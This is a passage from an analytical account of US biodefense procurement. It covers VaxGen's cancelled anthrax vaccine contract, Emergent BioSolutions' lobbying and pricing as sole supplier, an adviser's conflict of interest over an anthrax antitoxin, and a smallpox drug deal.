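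VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and a senior official described the loss of key staff as "massive." In the spring of 2005, the company found that an aluminum additive meant to make the vaccine more potent was weakening it, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. NIAID had at some point convened a panel of experts to help with the stability problem, but the help never came. NIAID says VaxGen turned down its offer to pay for experts, while VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

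In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on how it would judge unlicensed products for use in an emergency. The contract was based on the assumption that doctors would give the vaccine under the rules for experimental drugs, which required written consent from each person and clinical-trial reporting, both hard to manage for millions of people in an emergency. The BioShield Act created a simpler route, called emergency use authorization, but because it relaxed the safeguards for each patient, the FDA could ask for more evidence about the product beforehand. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a full license, but it read the draft guidance as describing a product 85% to 90% of the way there.

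VaxGen did not ask the FDA exactly what data it would need until December 2005, and the FDA answered in January 2006. HHS blamed the company for asking so late and denied that the FDA's guidance had changed the requirements. GAO put more of the blame on the government, concluding that neither the FDA nor VaxGen had understood until then how HHS meant to use the vaccine. The FDA also told VaxGen that in an emergency the new vaccine would be used only after all stockpiled BioThrax had been distributed. VaxGen took this to mean it now faced a higher standard. HHS disagreed, but conceded that the new vaccine had become less likely to be used.

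By May 2006 VaxGen did not expect to deliver any vaccine before late 2007. HHS extended the schedule but set a deadline of December 18 for starting the next phase 2 trial, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*. On November 3 the FDA blocked that trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine would be stable enough. The company missed the deadline, and HHS canceled the contract on December 19.

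Because the contract paid only on delivery, the BioShield fund paid VaxGen nothing, although NIAID had already spent about $100 million on the company's vaccine. VaxGen lost about $175 million of its own money. As a stopgap, HHS had bought 10 million doses of BioThrax, enough for 1.6 million people according to The Scientist's *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract*. Five years after the anthrax letters, the government had secured about 6% of the vaccine it said it needed.

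### The incumbent's campaign

BioPort, by now operating as Emergent BioSolutions, had a lot to lose from a better vaccine. The Los Angeles Times reported, in an investigation that CIDRAP summarizes, that Emergent's executives saw VaxGen's contract as a threat to the company's existence. Emergent nearly tripled its lobbying spending in 2004. From then until June 2007, it paid 52 lobbyists a total of $5.29 million. They included Jerome Hauer, a former acting head of emergency preparedness at HHS, and two former policy aides to Vice President Dick Cheney.

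The lobbyists argued that civilians were in danger without a stockpile, that Emergent could fill one while VaxGen had not proved it could, and that Emergent might stop making its vaccine unless the government bought some for civilians. The newspaper reported that Emergent and its allies in Congress had ridiculed VaxGen and attacked the competence or motives of officials who supported it. It concluded that these attacks had left officials who once backed VaxGen unwilling to help when the company needed more time. Philip Russell, a vaccine scientist and former senior biodefense official, said that politics had driven the cancellation and that VaxGen would probably have fixed the vaccine with a little more time. Russell had supported the program in government, which gave him a reason to defend it, but he had not advised or lobbied for either company.

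Representative Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican whose constituents included BioPort, contacted HHS six times about buying more of the company's vaccine, according to Government Executive's *Biodefense Showdown* (2006). His spokeswoman said he was not telling HHS to buy from his constituents, only arguing that no vaccine should have a single source. That principle is reasonable, but it was also a reason to keep VaxGen going, since BioPort was the only licensed source.

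Emergent's spokeswoman, Kimberly Root, replied that the lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest," because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians. HHS said that it had canceled the contract because VaxGen performed poorly, and that it had managed public money carefully.

Root's defense has some merit. Emergent's central claim, that its rival VaxGen had not shown it could deliver, was true. People with no apparent reason to favor Emergent had similar doubts. Christopher Shays, who had chaired the 1999 hearing on BioPort, questioned a strategy "that bets $800 million on an untested vaccine." Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Government Reform, supported buying the old vaccine until a better one existed, but he objected to paying for it from BioShield, which Congress had created to encourage new products.

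The lobbying probably had the most effect on the stopgap purchases and on HHS's patience. HHS ordered five million doses from Emergent in May 2005 for $122.7 million, or about $24.50 a dose, more than twice VaxGen's price. It ordered another five million a year later at about the same price. Emergent's total spending on lobbying was about 2% of the value of those two orders. VaxGen asked for the advance payment that the Act allowed, up to $87.75 million, and HHS refused. Noreen Hynes, who then ran the HHS office overseeing BioShield products, told the Los Angeles Times that she had sought permission to make such a payment and that officials "at the highest level" had said no. Her account is the best evidence that someone other than the program's managers was making the decisions, though it does not show who refused or whether a lobbyist had persuaded them.

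According to GAO, the contract failed because HHS awarded it too early, VaxGen accepted terms it had little hope of meeting, and the parties did not understand the requirements at the outset. That explanation covers three facts that lobbying cannot explain: the vaccine was unstable, the contract allowed only two years, and VaxGen gave itself poor odds before the lobbying campaign could have had much effect. GAO's report does not discuss lobbying, so it neither supports nor refutes the newspaper's account of why HHS lost patience. But the FDA stopped the trial because stability data were missing, and the newspaper's findings, as CIDRAP relays them, do not connect the lobbyists to that decision.

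GAO's account therefore better explains why VaxGen failed, while the newspaper's may help explain why HHS did not rescue it, as the Army had twice rescued BioPort. HHS's behavior after the cancellation also counts against the idea that Emergent controlled it. A department spokesman said HHS still wanted a vaccine just like VaxGen's, without the stability problems, and it later spent more than $40 million on developing one. By Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture, Emergent plainly intended to shift policy and benefited when policy shifted. The tests also require proof that HHS would have acted differently without the campaign, which is missing because VaxGen's failures had given HHS sufficient reason to cancel.

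Officials had already announced that 25 million people needed protection, so Emergent did not need to inflate the threat either. Its lobbyists could point out that the government had almost no vaccine for those people. The official estimate helped any company that could claim to be ready. In May 2008, VaxGen sold its vaccine to Emergent for $2 million, plus up to $8 million more, according to CIDRAP.

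### BARDA and the gap in funding

On the day HHS canceled VaxGen's contract, Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside HHS. Congress was responding to a funding gap that VaxGen's troubles had made obvious. NIAID paid for research and early trials but had no responsibility for turning the results into marketable products, and BioShield paid on delivery. Neither paid for the work in between, where VaxGen had failed, such as reformulating a vaccine, proving that it keeps in storage and learning to make millions of doses. Large drug companies could have paid for that work themselves, but they had stayed away.

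BARDA could fund this middle stage directly. The new law also let the government pay up to half of a BioShield contract's value as the company reached agreed milestones. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, that would have been almost $439 million before delivery, compared with a maximum advance of $87.75 million under the old rule. Between 2009 and 2013, Congress also moved about $1.8 billion of BioShield's original $5.6 billion to advanced development, according to the Congressional Research Service.

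The change made small companies less likely to run out of money, but it shifted much of the development risk to taxpayers, who would now lose money when a product failed. It also gave officials a stake in the products they evaluated. BARDA was to pay for a product's development and oversee its purchase for the stockpile, so the people judging whether a vaccine was ready to buy might already have spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. HHS gave BARDA's duties to the office that had run BioShield, despite widespread criticism of how that office had managed the program.

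More development funding also did not help test whether the number of doses was right or clarify the government's requirements. GAO recommended that, for future purchases, HHS state at the start how it intended to use a product and what the product had to achieve. HHS agreed that this was important, but GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

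## The adviser who sat on a drug company's board, 2001 to 2013

An adviser with a financial stake in an anthrax drug is known to have helped officials estimate the threat, which is not known to have happened with the vaccines. Richard Danzig, a lawyer who was Secretary of the Navy until January 2001, spent the next decade advising the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security on bioterrorism. He warned that terrorists could make anthrax that resists common antibiotics, and he urged the government to stockpile a new kind of drug against it. He was also a paid director of Human Genome Sciences, a Maryland biotechnology company that sold the government such a drug. *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* (Willman, 2013), a Los Angeles Times investigation, described both roles.

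The drug, raxibacumab, is an antitoxin, a manufactured antibody that attaches to protective antigen, the same part of the anthrax toxin that VaxGen's vaccine was meant to train the body to recognize. Antibiotics kill the anthrax bacterium but do not neutralize toxin it has already released. An infusion gives someone who is already ill the antibodies at once, without the weeks the body needs to produce them after vaccination.

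### From the board seat to the purchases

Human Genome Sciences named Danzig to its board on May 24, 2001, four months before the anthrax letters. Its chief executive said Danzig's high-level federal experience would "serve us well." After the letters, the company began looking for anthrax treatments among its experimental compounds. Danzig recalled telling the company, when he learned of the antitoxin in 2002, that the drug would benefit the public and be "economically a good thing for the company."

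Also in 2002, Danzig began holding invitation-only seminars on biological attacks for federal officials. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for them. He asked officials how they would respond if terrorists struck one city after another, a danger he called "reload." Philip Russell, the vaccine scientist who later criticized the cancellation of VaxGen's contract, attended and said the seminars created a consensus about the threat.

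Human Genome Sciences announced in March 2003 that it was developing raxibacumab. In May its chief executive, William Haseltine, told a House committee that the company could not go further without a federal commitment to buy the drug. Three months later the National Defense University published *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (Danzig 2003), a report funded by the Pentagon. Most of its 12 recommendations covered matters unrelated to the company's drug, such as detectors and smallpox vaccination. The fifth called for a "triad" of antibiotics, a vaccine and a third type of treatment, and for production of the third to begin "as soon as possible." Danzig listed antitoxins as one of three options for the third treatment and named no product.

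Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge issued the first material threat determination for anthrax in January 2004, on the advice of John Vitko, a senior department official, and his staff. In June 2006 HHS ordered 20,000 courses of raxibacumab. HHS's *Medical Countermeasures for Anthrax* gives the price as $165.2 million, while Willman puts it at $174 million. On September 22, 2006, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, issued a separate determination for anthrax resistant to several drugs. From 2009 onward, the Obama administration ordered another 45,000 doses for $160 million. By Willman's count, the government had by then spent $334 million on 65,000 doses, or about $5,100 each, and was still the only customer.

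Danzig received at least $1,054,255 from the company between 2001 and 2012, nearly half of it from stock options. He also bought 3,000 shares, on which he says he made no profit. His earnings depended on the company as a whole, and BioWorld wrote at the time of the first order that another drug, Albuferon, remained the key to an eventual profit. But raxibacumab was the first product the company sold, and the company's president told Wall Street analysts that the order would be good for shareholders.

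### How easily could someone make a resistant strain?

By 2007, HHS had stockpiled enough antibiotics to treat more than 40 million people. If those drugs work, an antitoxin mainly helps patients whom doctors reach too late, but it might be one of the few treatments left if the drugs fail. A warning about antibiotic-resistant anthrax therefore raises r, the share of the loss that the antitoxin would avert, because it lowers the value of antibiotics, which are far cheaper.

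Danzig wrote in his report that developing a resistant strain was "quite easy" and that even high school biology students understand that it can be done. Paul Keim, an anthrax geneticist at Northern Arizona University, told Willman that the work would be beyond even someone with graduate training. Citing his own published research, he added that making anthrax resistant would weaken it and usually leave it unable to kill. Several other biodefense scientists agreed that the task would not be easy. US intelligence agencies had never established that any country or terrorist group had made such a weapon, and common antibiotics worked against the anthrax in the 2001 letters.

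Danzig and Keim were partly answering different questions. Danzig was describing how hard it is to make a germ resistant, and Keim how hard it is to make a resistant germ that still works as a weapon. Danzig conceded in an endnote that a resistant strain might be less virulent. But in his fifth recommendation he left out that qualification and told officials to recognize that terrorists could "readily" attack with a resistant strain. Officials who read only the recommendations would not have known that this one went further than the evidence in the report's notes.

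The drug's benefit was also uncertain. Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with anthrax, so they tested its effectiveness only on animals. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel Finds Animal Models Predict Human Response To HGS Anthrax Drug*, the FDA's outside advisers accepted those tests in October 2009 as a guide to how people would respond, but wanted more evidence that adding the drug to antibiotics worked better than antibiotics alone. The FDA approved it in December 2012. The drug acts on the toxin, so it should still work when the bacteria resist antibiotics, but none of the animal tests had used a resistant strain, and its effectiveness against the threat Danzig had described had not been confirmed.

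### Who knew about the board seat

Danzig wrote seven papers on bioterrorism between 2001 and 2013, and Willman found that only the 2003 report mentioned Human Genome Sciences. In that report's 41st endnote, Danzig wrote that he was a director of the company and had encouraged it to develop an antitoxin. He wrote that he did not believe any financial interest had distorted his views, but that "readers will want to make their own determination." He added that other suppliers could make an antitoxin. A biographical note on the last page also listed the directorship. Danzig says he reported it each year on the confidential forms that federal advisers must file.

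Few of the officials Danzig advised seem to have learned of his board seat. Russell, Vitko and five other current or former biodefense officials told Willman that they had not known, though another former official said Danzig had told him at their first meeting. When Willman informed Russell, Russell called it "a horrible conflict of interest." Vitko did not know even though, by his account, he had read the 2003 report, which disclosed the tie, and paid attention to it. The report thanks both Vitko and Russell among the experts Danzig consulted. CIDRAP's *Expert offers plan to make federal biodefense program more coherent*, a trade-press summary of the report from October 2003, relayed the claim that resistant strains would be easy to make and the call for a third treatment, but did not mention the board seat.

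When asked whether he brought up the directorship in meetings with officials, Danzig said he would have if he thought it "might cause somebody who knew about it to discount my views." This left Danzig, who had the conflict, to decide whether to disclose it. Russell's reaction suggests that at least one listener would have wanted to know.

Besides citing his disclosures, Danzig told Willman that the directorship posed no conflict, that he had tried to improve officials' understanding of biological threats, and that he had never lobbied the government to buy raxibacumab. He had considered whether to keep quiet about something he believed to be true, and decided that he could comment "in general, as a policy matter, not as a particular procurement." He said his concern about resistant anthrax came from people with more technical skill than he had. One of them, Robert Kadlec, a bioterrorism adviser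 in the Bush White House, confirmed that he and others shared it. Danzig had also been interested in biological warfare well before the company had an anthrax drug.

Nothing in the public record contradicts Danzig's claim to be sincere, or shows him asking anyone to buy the drug. The line between policy and procurement is less convincing as a safeguard, because very few companies had an anthrax antitoxin. A general recommendation to produce such a drug was worth nearly as much to Human Genome Sciences as an endorsement by name. Danzig could have given the same seminars and made the other 11 recommendations, and left the case for a third treatment to someone with no stake in one.

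### Did the advice lead to the purchases?

People on both sides of the transactions thought Danzig's warnings, or warnings like them, mattered. Vitko said Danzig's views informed decisions on "how many countermeasures do you need, of what kind." Haseltine said the theoretical threat of engineered anthrax was a key factor in selling the drug. He recalled that officials had an "empty box" for resistant anthrax, and "we were able to fill that box for them."

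The dates complicate this account, because the determination on resistant anthrax came three months after the first order, so HHS cannot have needed it to place that order. HHS's *Project BioShield Annual Report to Congress* (2006) lists August 12, 2004 beside the anthrax treatments, apparently the date the purchase was approved. The determination then in force covered anthrax in general. HHS also gave a different reason for buying. In CIDRAP's *HHS to buy 20,000 courses of anthrax antitoxin* (2006), Gerald Parker, a senior department official, said the toxin had caused most of the anthrax deaths in 2001, which is an argument for an antitoxin even if antibiotics work. A month after the first order, HHS also bought 10,000 courses of a rival antitoxin from Cangene, a Canadian company, for $143.8 million. That purchase did not favor Human Genome Sciences, since HHS paid Cangene about $14,400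 a course, against $8,300 for raxibacumab.

Danzig could still have had an influence earlier. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) traces the first BioShield purchases to a requirements document that several departments and the White House drew up in 2003, while his seminars were under way. HHS says an interagency group of experts recommended buying anthrax treatments, and the usual approvals followed. The group's deliberations were not public. Danzig may only have put into words a concern that the group already shared with Kadlec, but his part was much larger if his seminars produced that concern, as Russell's account suggests.

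The second determination matches Danzig's theme more closely, but its basis is also secret. Vitko described the reasoning as "forward-looking," based on how the threat might evolve. A determination does not mean that officials expect an attack. Chertoff (2008), in *Determination Pursuant to §564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, wrote that the government had no credible information about an imminent anthrax attack, and took the existing finding on anthrax to imply only a "non-negligible possibility" that the risk would rise. From 2006 Danzig also sat on a panel, chaired by Vitko, that assessed gaps in the nation's biological defenses for senior officials. Both men declined to discuss its work. There is fairly good evidence that Danzig changed how officials thought about anthrax, but only poor evidence on whether they would have bought less antitoxin without him.

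### The law and the senator's request

As Willman notes, federal law forbids government employees and paid advisers to advise the government on anything in which they, or a company they help direct, have a financial stake. The criminal statute applies to a "particular matter," such as a contract, and Danzig's distinction between policy and procurement is similar. Whether he kept to what was permitted depends partly on what he told officials in private.

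Soon after Willman's article appeared in May 2013, Senator Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat who chaired a subcommittee on federal contracting, asked the inspectors general of the Pentagon and Homeland Security to investigate Danzig's consulting contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senator seeks review of government purchase of anthrax drug*, she was concerned that he "may have improperly influenced the government's assessment of the need" for anthrax countermeasures. Danzig answered that he had "repeatedly and appropriately disclosed" his position and had never lobbied for the drug.

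A press release from Senator Claire McCaskill's office, *McCaskill Slams Waste in Biowatch Program, Demands Answers on Billions in Spending*, wrongly called the company the only developer of such a drug, since HHS had also bought Cangene's. It also describes McCaskill questioning Tara O'Toole, the Homeland Security under secretary for science, who first said she knew nothing about Danzig's efforts and then admitted she had read reports about them. Neither inspector general appears to have published any findings, so the allegation remains unresolved.

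### The smallpox drug contract of 2011

Two years earlier, the same newspaper had questioned a larger contract, where the alleged influence was on the bidding and pricing. In May 2011 HHS agreed to pay Siga Technologies, a New York company, $433 million for 1.7 million doses of a smallpox pill. The only verified stocks of smallpox are in two government repositories, one Russian and one American, and the United States already owned enough vaccine for its whole population. The pill was for patients diagnosed too late for the vaccine to help. Donald Henderson, who had led the global eradication of the disease, asked "how much more do we need?" Nicole Lurie, the HHS official in charge, cited the government's 2004 finding that smallpox was a material threat. "I don't put probabilities around anything in terms of imminent or not," she said. Without even a rough estimate of the probability of an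 attack, nobody can judge whether $433 million is a sensible price.

Siga originally won the contract in a competition reserved for small businesses. A rival, Chimerix, protested, and federal officials ruled that Siga was too big because of its ties to the investor Ronald Perelman's holding company. HHS then invited only Siga to bid, on the ground that no other company could deliver in time. An HHS contracting officer called that rationale "a stretch." The Los Angeles Times' *Cost, need questioned in $433-million smallpox drug deal* (2011) reported that government negotiators wanted to pay about $170 a dose, while Siga argued for a price based on the drug's value to the nation. Siga's chief executive, Eric Rose, asked to deal with someone more senior. Two days later Lurie wrote to promise a new lead negotiator. The final price was roughly $255 a dose, about $85 more than the negotiators had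 wanted to pay, for a total difference of about $145 million.

Until January 2011, Rose had also sat on a federal board that advised Lurie on biodefense, although the newspaper reported no advice from him on smallpox drugs. Perelman was a major donor, mostly to Democrats. Lurie said HHS had awarded the contract strictly on merit. She denied writing to Rose about the contract until her department acknowledged the letter, which it said reflected the purchase's importance to national security. Siga's representatives said that the price matched the drug's value and that nobody had lobbied for this contract.

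The documents show that a company's complaint led the government to change its negotiator, which is more direct evidence of influence than anything in the Danzig case. They don't show that Siga affected the estimate of the smallpox threat, which officials had made seven years earlier. McCaskill asked HHS's inspector general to review this contract too, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2011). Some officials had doubted that the FDA could ever approve the pill, because nobody could test it on people with smallpox, but the agency approved it in 2018.

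## One supplier and one buyer, 2007 to 2020

After HHS canceled VaxGen's contract, Emergent BioSolutions was the only company selling a licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States, and the federal government was almost its only customer. By October 2007, HHS had ordered 18.75 million doses of BioThrax on top of the 10 million it had bought as a stopgap.

### A purchase that repeats

Vaccine expires, so a government that wants to keep a fixed number of doses must keep buying them. GAO warned in October 2007 that more than $100 million worth of BioThrax could go to waste each year. Lots worth $12 million had already expired, about $123 million worth would expire in 2008, and another $106 million worth would expire in 2009. The total value of these lots is close to what HHS had paid for its first 10 million doses, so nearly all of those doses would expire within five years of the first order.

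GAO proposed a shared inventory in which the military, which was vaccinating troops, would use the oldest doses and HHS would replace them with fresh ones. Emergent agreed that this would reduce waste, although it would also have reduced Emergent's sales. HHS objected, fairly, to the word "waste," since every stockpiled drug eventually expires if no emergency comes. It liked the idea of sharing but said that differences in funding and liability rules prevented it, and that it would save at most $25 million a year. GAO replied that the military had bought about $55 million of BioThrax in a single contract year, and that saving anything near $100 million would also require HHS to reconsider how much vaccine it needed.

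HHS was still aiming for the 75 million doses it had once ordered from VaxGen. Much of the public record of what followed comes from *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile*, a March 2021 New York Times investigation that drew on 40,000 pages of documents and more than 60 interviews. The newspaper reported that by October 2010 the government had spent over $900 million toward that target and was buying nearly every dose Emergent could make. A year later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then managed the stockpile, agreed to buy up to 44.75 million doses over five years for as much as $1.25 billion, or about $28 a dose (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*).

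That contract came to about nine million doses a year. If a dose lasts four years, that rate can sustain a stockpile of at most 36 million, less than half the target. The government would therefore always be short of its own target, and the requirement was in effect a standing order for everything the factory produced.

### How the two sides bargained

Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. The price is not set by competition and can fall anywhere between the lowest at which the seller would keep its factory open and the highest the buyer would pay rather than go without. Where it falls depends largely on what each side would lose without a deal. The mutual dependency that Rodrigues had described in 1999 had not eased. Because the buyer needs the seller to stay in business, the seller can bargain by threatening to close, even though closing would hurt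 the seller too. The threat works best when the buyer cannot see the seller's costs and so cannot tell whether the threat is real.

The New York Times found that the vaccine's price rose from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to about $28 in 2010 and about $30 by 2021, a nearly sixfold increase after inflation. Over 15 years, Emergent's gross margin on the vaccine was about 75%. "We overpaid," said Ali Khan, who ran the CDC office managing the stockpile until 2014. Nina DeLorenzo, an Emergent spokeswoman, replied that the vaccine and the factory had needed large, long-overdue investments, and that nobody could protect people from anthrax "for less than the cost of a latte."

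DeLorenzo is right that 1998 is a poor starting point, because the original price was probably below cost. The gross margin is harder to dismiss because it compares the price with the company's own expenses. That margin also has to cover research and overhead, but taxpayers paid for some of the company's investments separately. The government gave Emergent more than $100 million to expand the Michigan factory and, in the five years before the article, nearly half a billion dollars for research and development.

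From 2010 through 2018, the government spent more than 40% of its stockpile budget, which averaged $560 million a year, on the vaccine. That came to at least $2 billion in all. From 2010, Emergent spent an average of about $3 million a year on lobbying, roughly as much as AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb, whose revenues were at least 17 times larger. Robert Burrows, its vice president for investor relations, told a conference in 2016, "I don't have a marketing expense. I have lobbying expense." DeLorenzo called the lobbying "education-focused" and said it was necessary because the government had not given biodefense enough priority.

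A competing vaccine would have weakened Emergent's position, but the company owned one of the most likely competitors. It had bought VaxGen's unfinished vaccine in 2008, and in 2010 it persuaded the government to keep funding the research. Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that this amounted to "throwing away money." The company had collected about $85 million by 2016, when the government canceled the research contract and Emergent shelved the vaccine. DeLorenzo said that when federal funding ends, Emergent reconsiders whether a product makes business sense, and that no one else had succeeded in developing a new anthrax vaccine either. Developing vaccines is difficult, as VaxGen had shown, so the failure alone is not evidence of sabotage. But Emergent was earning a 75% margin on the old vaccine, so it had little reason to hurry the replacement.

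### How much illness the vaccine would prevent

Antibiotics are the main defense after an anthrax attack, so the vaccine's value depends on how much it adds to them. In 2004 HHS convened a group of modelers to advise it on this question. One team, Sid Baccam and M. Boechler of the disaster-preparedness firm IEM, published its results in 2007 in *Public Health Response to an Anthrax Attack*. According to The New York Times, they found that prompt antibiotics after a large outdoor release would probably reduce serious illness by more than 80%, and that vaccination would then reduce it by an additional 4%. Baccam said the team had regularly updated the analysis through 2016 with similar results, and called the vaccine's benefit "marginal." IEM did not sell a vaccine, and its conclusion was awkward for HHS, which had commissioned the work and was buying the vaccine.

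The newspaper does not say what the 4% is a share of. Suppose 100,000 people would become seriously ill without treatment and antibiotics would protect 80,000 of them. If the 4% is a share of the 100,000, as the word "additional" suggests, the vaccine would protect another 4,000. If it is a share of the 20,000 whom antibiotics fail to protect, the vaccine would protect only 800.

Hupert, Wattson and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Hospital Surge after a Large-Scale Anthrax Attack*, another team in the HHS group, list the IEM model's main assumptions:

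- Antibiotics always work for people who take them before symptoms appear.
- For the first 15 days, 90% of people take them as directed.
- Without antibiotics, everyone infected falls ill, after a median of 2.3 to 12.7 days depending on how many spores they inhaled.
- Officials start handing out antibiotics 2, 3.5 or 6 days after the attack and need 2, 6 or 10 days to finish.

The vaccine takes weeks to work, so it mainly helps people who stop taking antibiotics while spores are still dormant in their lungs. In *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax*, Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues (2002) found that after the 2001 letters only 44% of people at six exposure sites adhered to the 60-day course of antibiotics, and only 21% at one New York postal facility. The model's 90% covers only the first 15 days, so these figures do not contradict it, but the vaccine could be worth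 more if people stopped taking their pills sooner than the modelers expected. It would also be worth much more against a strain that resists antibiotics, the danger that Danzig had stressed.

DeLorenzo said that the IEM study did not reflect all the research and that the government considers many factors. Independent work does support using the vaccine and antibiotics together. CIDRAP's *Postexposure shot and antibiotics make best anthrax defense* describes a model in which the combination prevented more illness and cost less than vaccination alone. *Use of Anthrax Vaccine in the United States* (2019), from the CDC's outside advisers, also recommends vaccination alongside antibiotics after exposure. But advice to vaccinate people who have breathed in spores does not determine how many doses to store.

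Money spent on distributing antibiotics faster might have prevented more illness. In the model built by Hupert and colleagues, 86% to 87% of exposed people would escape illness if officials began distributing antibiotics two days after the attack and finished in two days. Each additional day of delay in starting would put another 5.2% to 6.5% of exposed people in the hospital. The two models differ in their details, but on these figures, starting one day earlier could do more good than adding the vaccine.

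The formula p × L × r gives a rough idea of how likely an attack must be to justify the purchases. If the vaccine averts 4% of the loss and costs $224 million a year, it pays for itself only if the expected loss, p × L, is at least $5.6 billion a year. For an attack that would cost $1 trillion, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 180, or one in 36 if the vaccine protects only 800 people in the example above. The intelligence agencies last mentioned anthrax in their public threat assessment in 2012, when they rated a mass attack with a biological weapon "unlikely." An attack with a yearly chance of one in 180 is also unlikely, so that rating does not show whether the vaccine was worth its cost.

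### Attempts to buy less, 2010 to 2015

The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 killed an estimated 12,000 Americans and left the stockpile short of protective gear. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), the interagency group of federal officials who decide what goes into the stockpile, ordered a review. It concluded in 2010 that one threat was taking up too much of the money, and recommended products useful in many emergencies, such as ventilators, reusable masks and diagnostic tests. The review did not single out BioThrax, and the vaccine's share of the budget stayed above 40%.

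In 2013 a team of health and homeland security officials began to reassess the target of 75 million doses. Kenneth Bernard, a Bush adviser who helped set the target, says it was only a rough starting point. Two people involved in the reassessment told The New York Times that the team thought a smaller supply would still prepare the country for a range of plausible attacks. Government researchers separately found that two doses of BioThrax protected almost as well as three. That finding alone would have reduced the requirement for 25 million people from 75 million doses to 50 million.

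In 2015 the stockpile's managers recommended buying less vaccine and spending the savings on other needs. Emergent's spending on lobbying rose above $4 million that year. The company hired half a dozen lobbyists from a firm led by a former chief of staff to Senator Lamar Alexander, the Tennessee Republican who led the health committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which controlled the CDC's budget, then urged the CDC to "consider maintaining its planned procurement" of the vaccine if prices or the PHEMCE's requirements changed. This meant the CDC should consider buying as planned even if officials decided that the country needed less. The government went on to buy $300 million worth of BioThrax.

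Thomas Frieden, then the CDC director, said it was hard to resist the argument that "you're not protecting the country against anthrax." Nicole Lurie, the HHS official who led the PHEMCE, said cutting back was especially risky for a Democratic administration because a Republican Congress could accuse it of being soft on terrorism. Their accounts fit the unequal blame that Mueller and Stewart describe, though both officials had an interest in explaining why they had not bought less. Representative Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican who once chaired a House subcommittee overseeing stockpile spending, had received $16,000 from Emergent's political action committee. He said the company was making "an absolutely appropriate argument" when it told Congress that nobody would make a product unless the government bought enough to keep the production line open. Alexander, who received $3,500 from the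 same committee, said after retiring that today "we would not allow anthrax to take up half the budget."

### The 2016 rescue

In June 2016 the CDC announced that its next contract would cover about six million doses a year, down from nine million. Emergent's share price fell, and shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had misled them. Court records from the lawsuit contain an email from a lobbyist to the office of Senator Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican whose subcommittee controlled the stockpile's budget. According to the email, Blunt had asked for a one-page summary of Emergent's complaint about the CDC's contracting before visiting the agency. By then Emergent's political action committee had given him $10,000, and less than a week later a trade group led in part by the company's chief lobbyist gave him an award. Blunt's spokeswoman said he did not intervene for the company.

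Emergent's executives also appealed directly to health officials in calls. They warned of job losses in Lansing and said the company might have to shrink and stop supplying some products, according to two officials who took part. One of them, Rick Bright, recalled the executives "pouring it on — how poor they were." Richard Hatchett, another official on the calls, had doubts about diverting money from other threats, but he said that with one supplier and one customer, "the customer needs the partner to survive."

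The government agreed to add about $100 million from the budget of BARDA, the agency Congress had created to develop new countermeasures. In December 2016, Michael Fitzhugh of BioWorld put the combined plans for further purchases at up to $1.1 billion. BioCentury's *Emergent BioSolutions, HHS infectious news* describes a $911 million CDC contract from that month and a separate two-year BARDA contract for $100 million. At $30 a dose, the CDC's reduction would have cost Emergent about $90 million a year, and the BARDA contract made up roughly $50 million of that. Emergent recovered slightly more than half of the potential loss, so the officials who wanted to buy less achieved part of their aim.

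The claim that Emergent might have to close looks doubtful on its own figures. Six million doses at $30 would bring in $180 million a year. At a 75% margin, making nine million doses would cost about $68 million. Even if cutting production to six million saved nothing, some $112 million would remain for everything else. But the 75% is a long-term average, and the company may have relied on the vaccine's profits to meet other obligations. Auditors could have tested the claim by inspecting Emergent's books, as Pentagon auditors had done with BioPort in 1999.

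A year after the rescue, Emergent spent about $200 million in cash to acquire Sanofi's smallpox vaccine and GlaxoSmithKline's anthrax treatment, both of which the government was already buying for the stockpile. Bright said that he and others felt used. DeLorenzo denied that the acquisitions showed Emergent had been better off than it claimed.

This is stronger evidence of capture than anything in the VaxGen case. The government's analysts had recommended buying less, the company worked openly to prevent that, and officials then spent more than they had planned. But Hatchett's reason would have mattered even to an official who had never met a lobbyist. The government had not secured a second supplier in nearly two decades, so paying to keep the first one in business may have been sensible.

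### Robert Kadlec and the successor vaccine

In 2017 Robert Kadlec, an Air Force physician, took over Lurie's job in the Trump administration. He had been one of the Bush White House officials who shared Danzig's fear of resistant anthrax, and he had also consulted for Emergent. Kadlec told The New York Times that in 2013 and 2014 the company paid him "several thousand dollars a month" to give talks on biodefense products at international conferences. His concern about anthrax predated those payments, so they could not have caused it, but the conflict of interest was still a reason to let someone else decide on Emergent's contracts.

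Kadlec instead took more control over purchasing and reduced the authority of the PHEMCE, the group that had proposed buying less BioThrax. In 2018 he backed moving the stockpile from the CDC to his office. He described the changes as streamlining a cumbersome bureaucracy. Frieden, who had opposed the move, said it "had almost as an explicit goal to give the lobbyists more say." Frieden was defending the authority of the CDC, which he used to head, and the newspaper cites no document that states such a goal.

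By 2019 three companies had leading candidates to replace BioThrax, and early research suggested that each would work in two doses. Emergent's candidate, AV7909, was essentially an enhanced version of BioThrax. Former health officials said the other two used more modern technology that could produce vaccine faster and more consistently, and that their makers were promising significant savings. AV7909 had the advantage of being further along in development.

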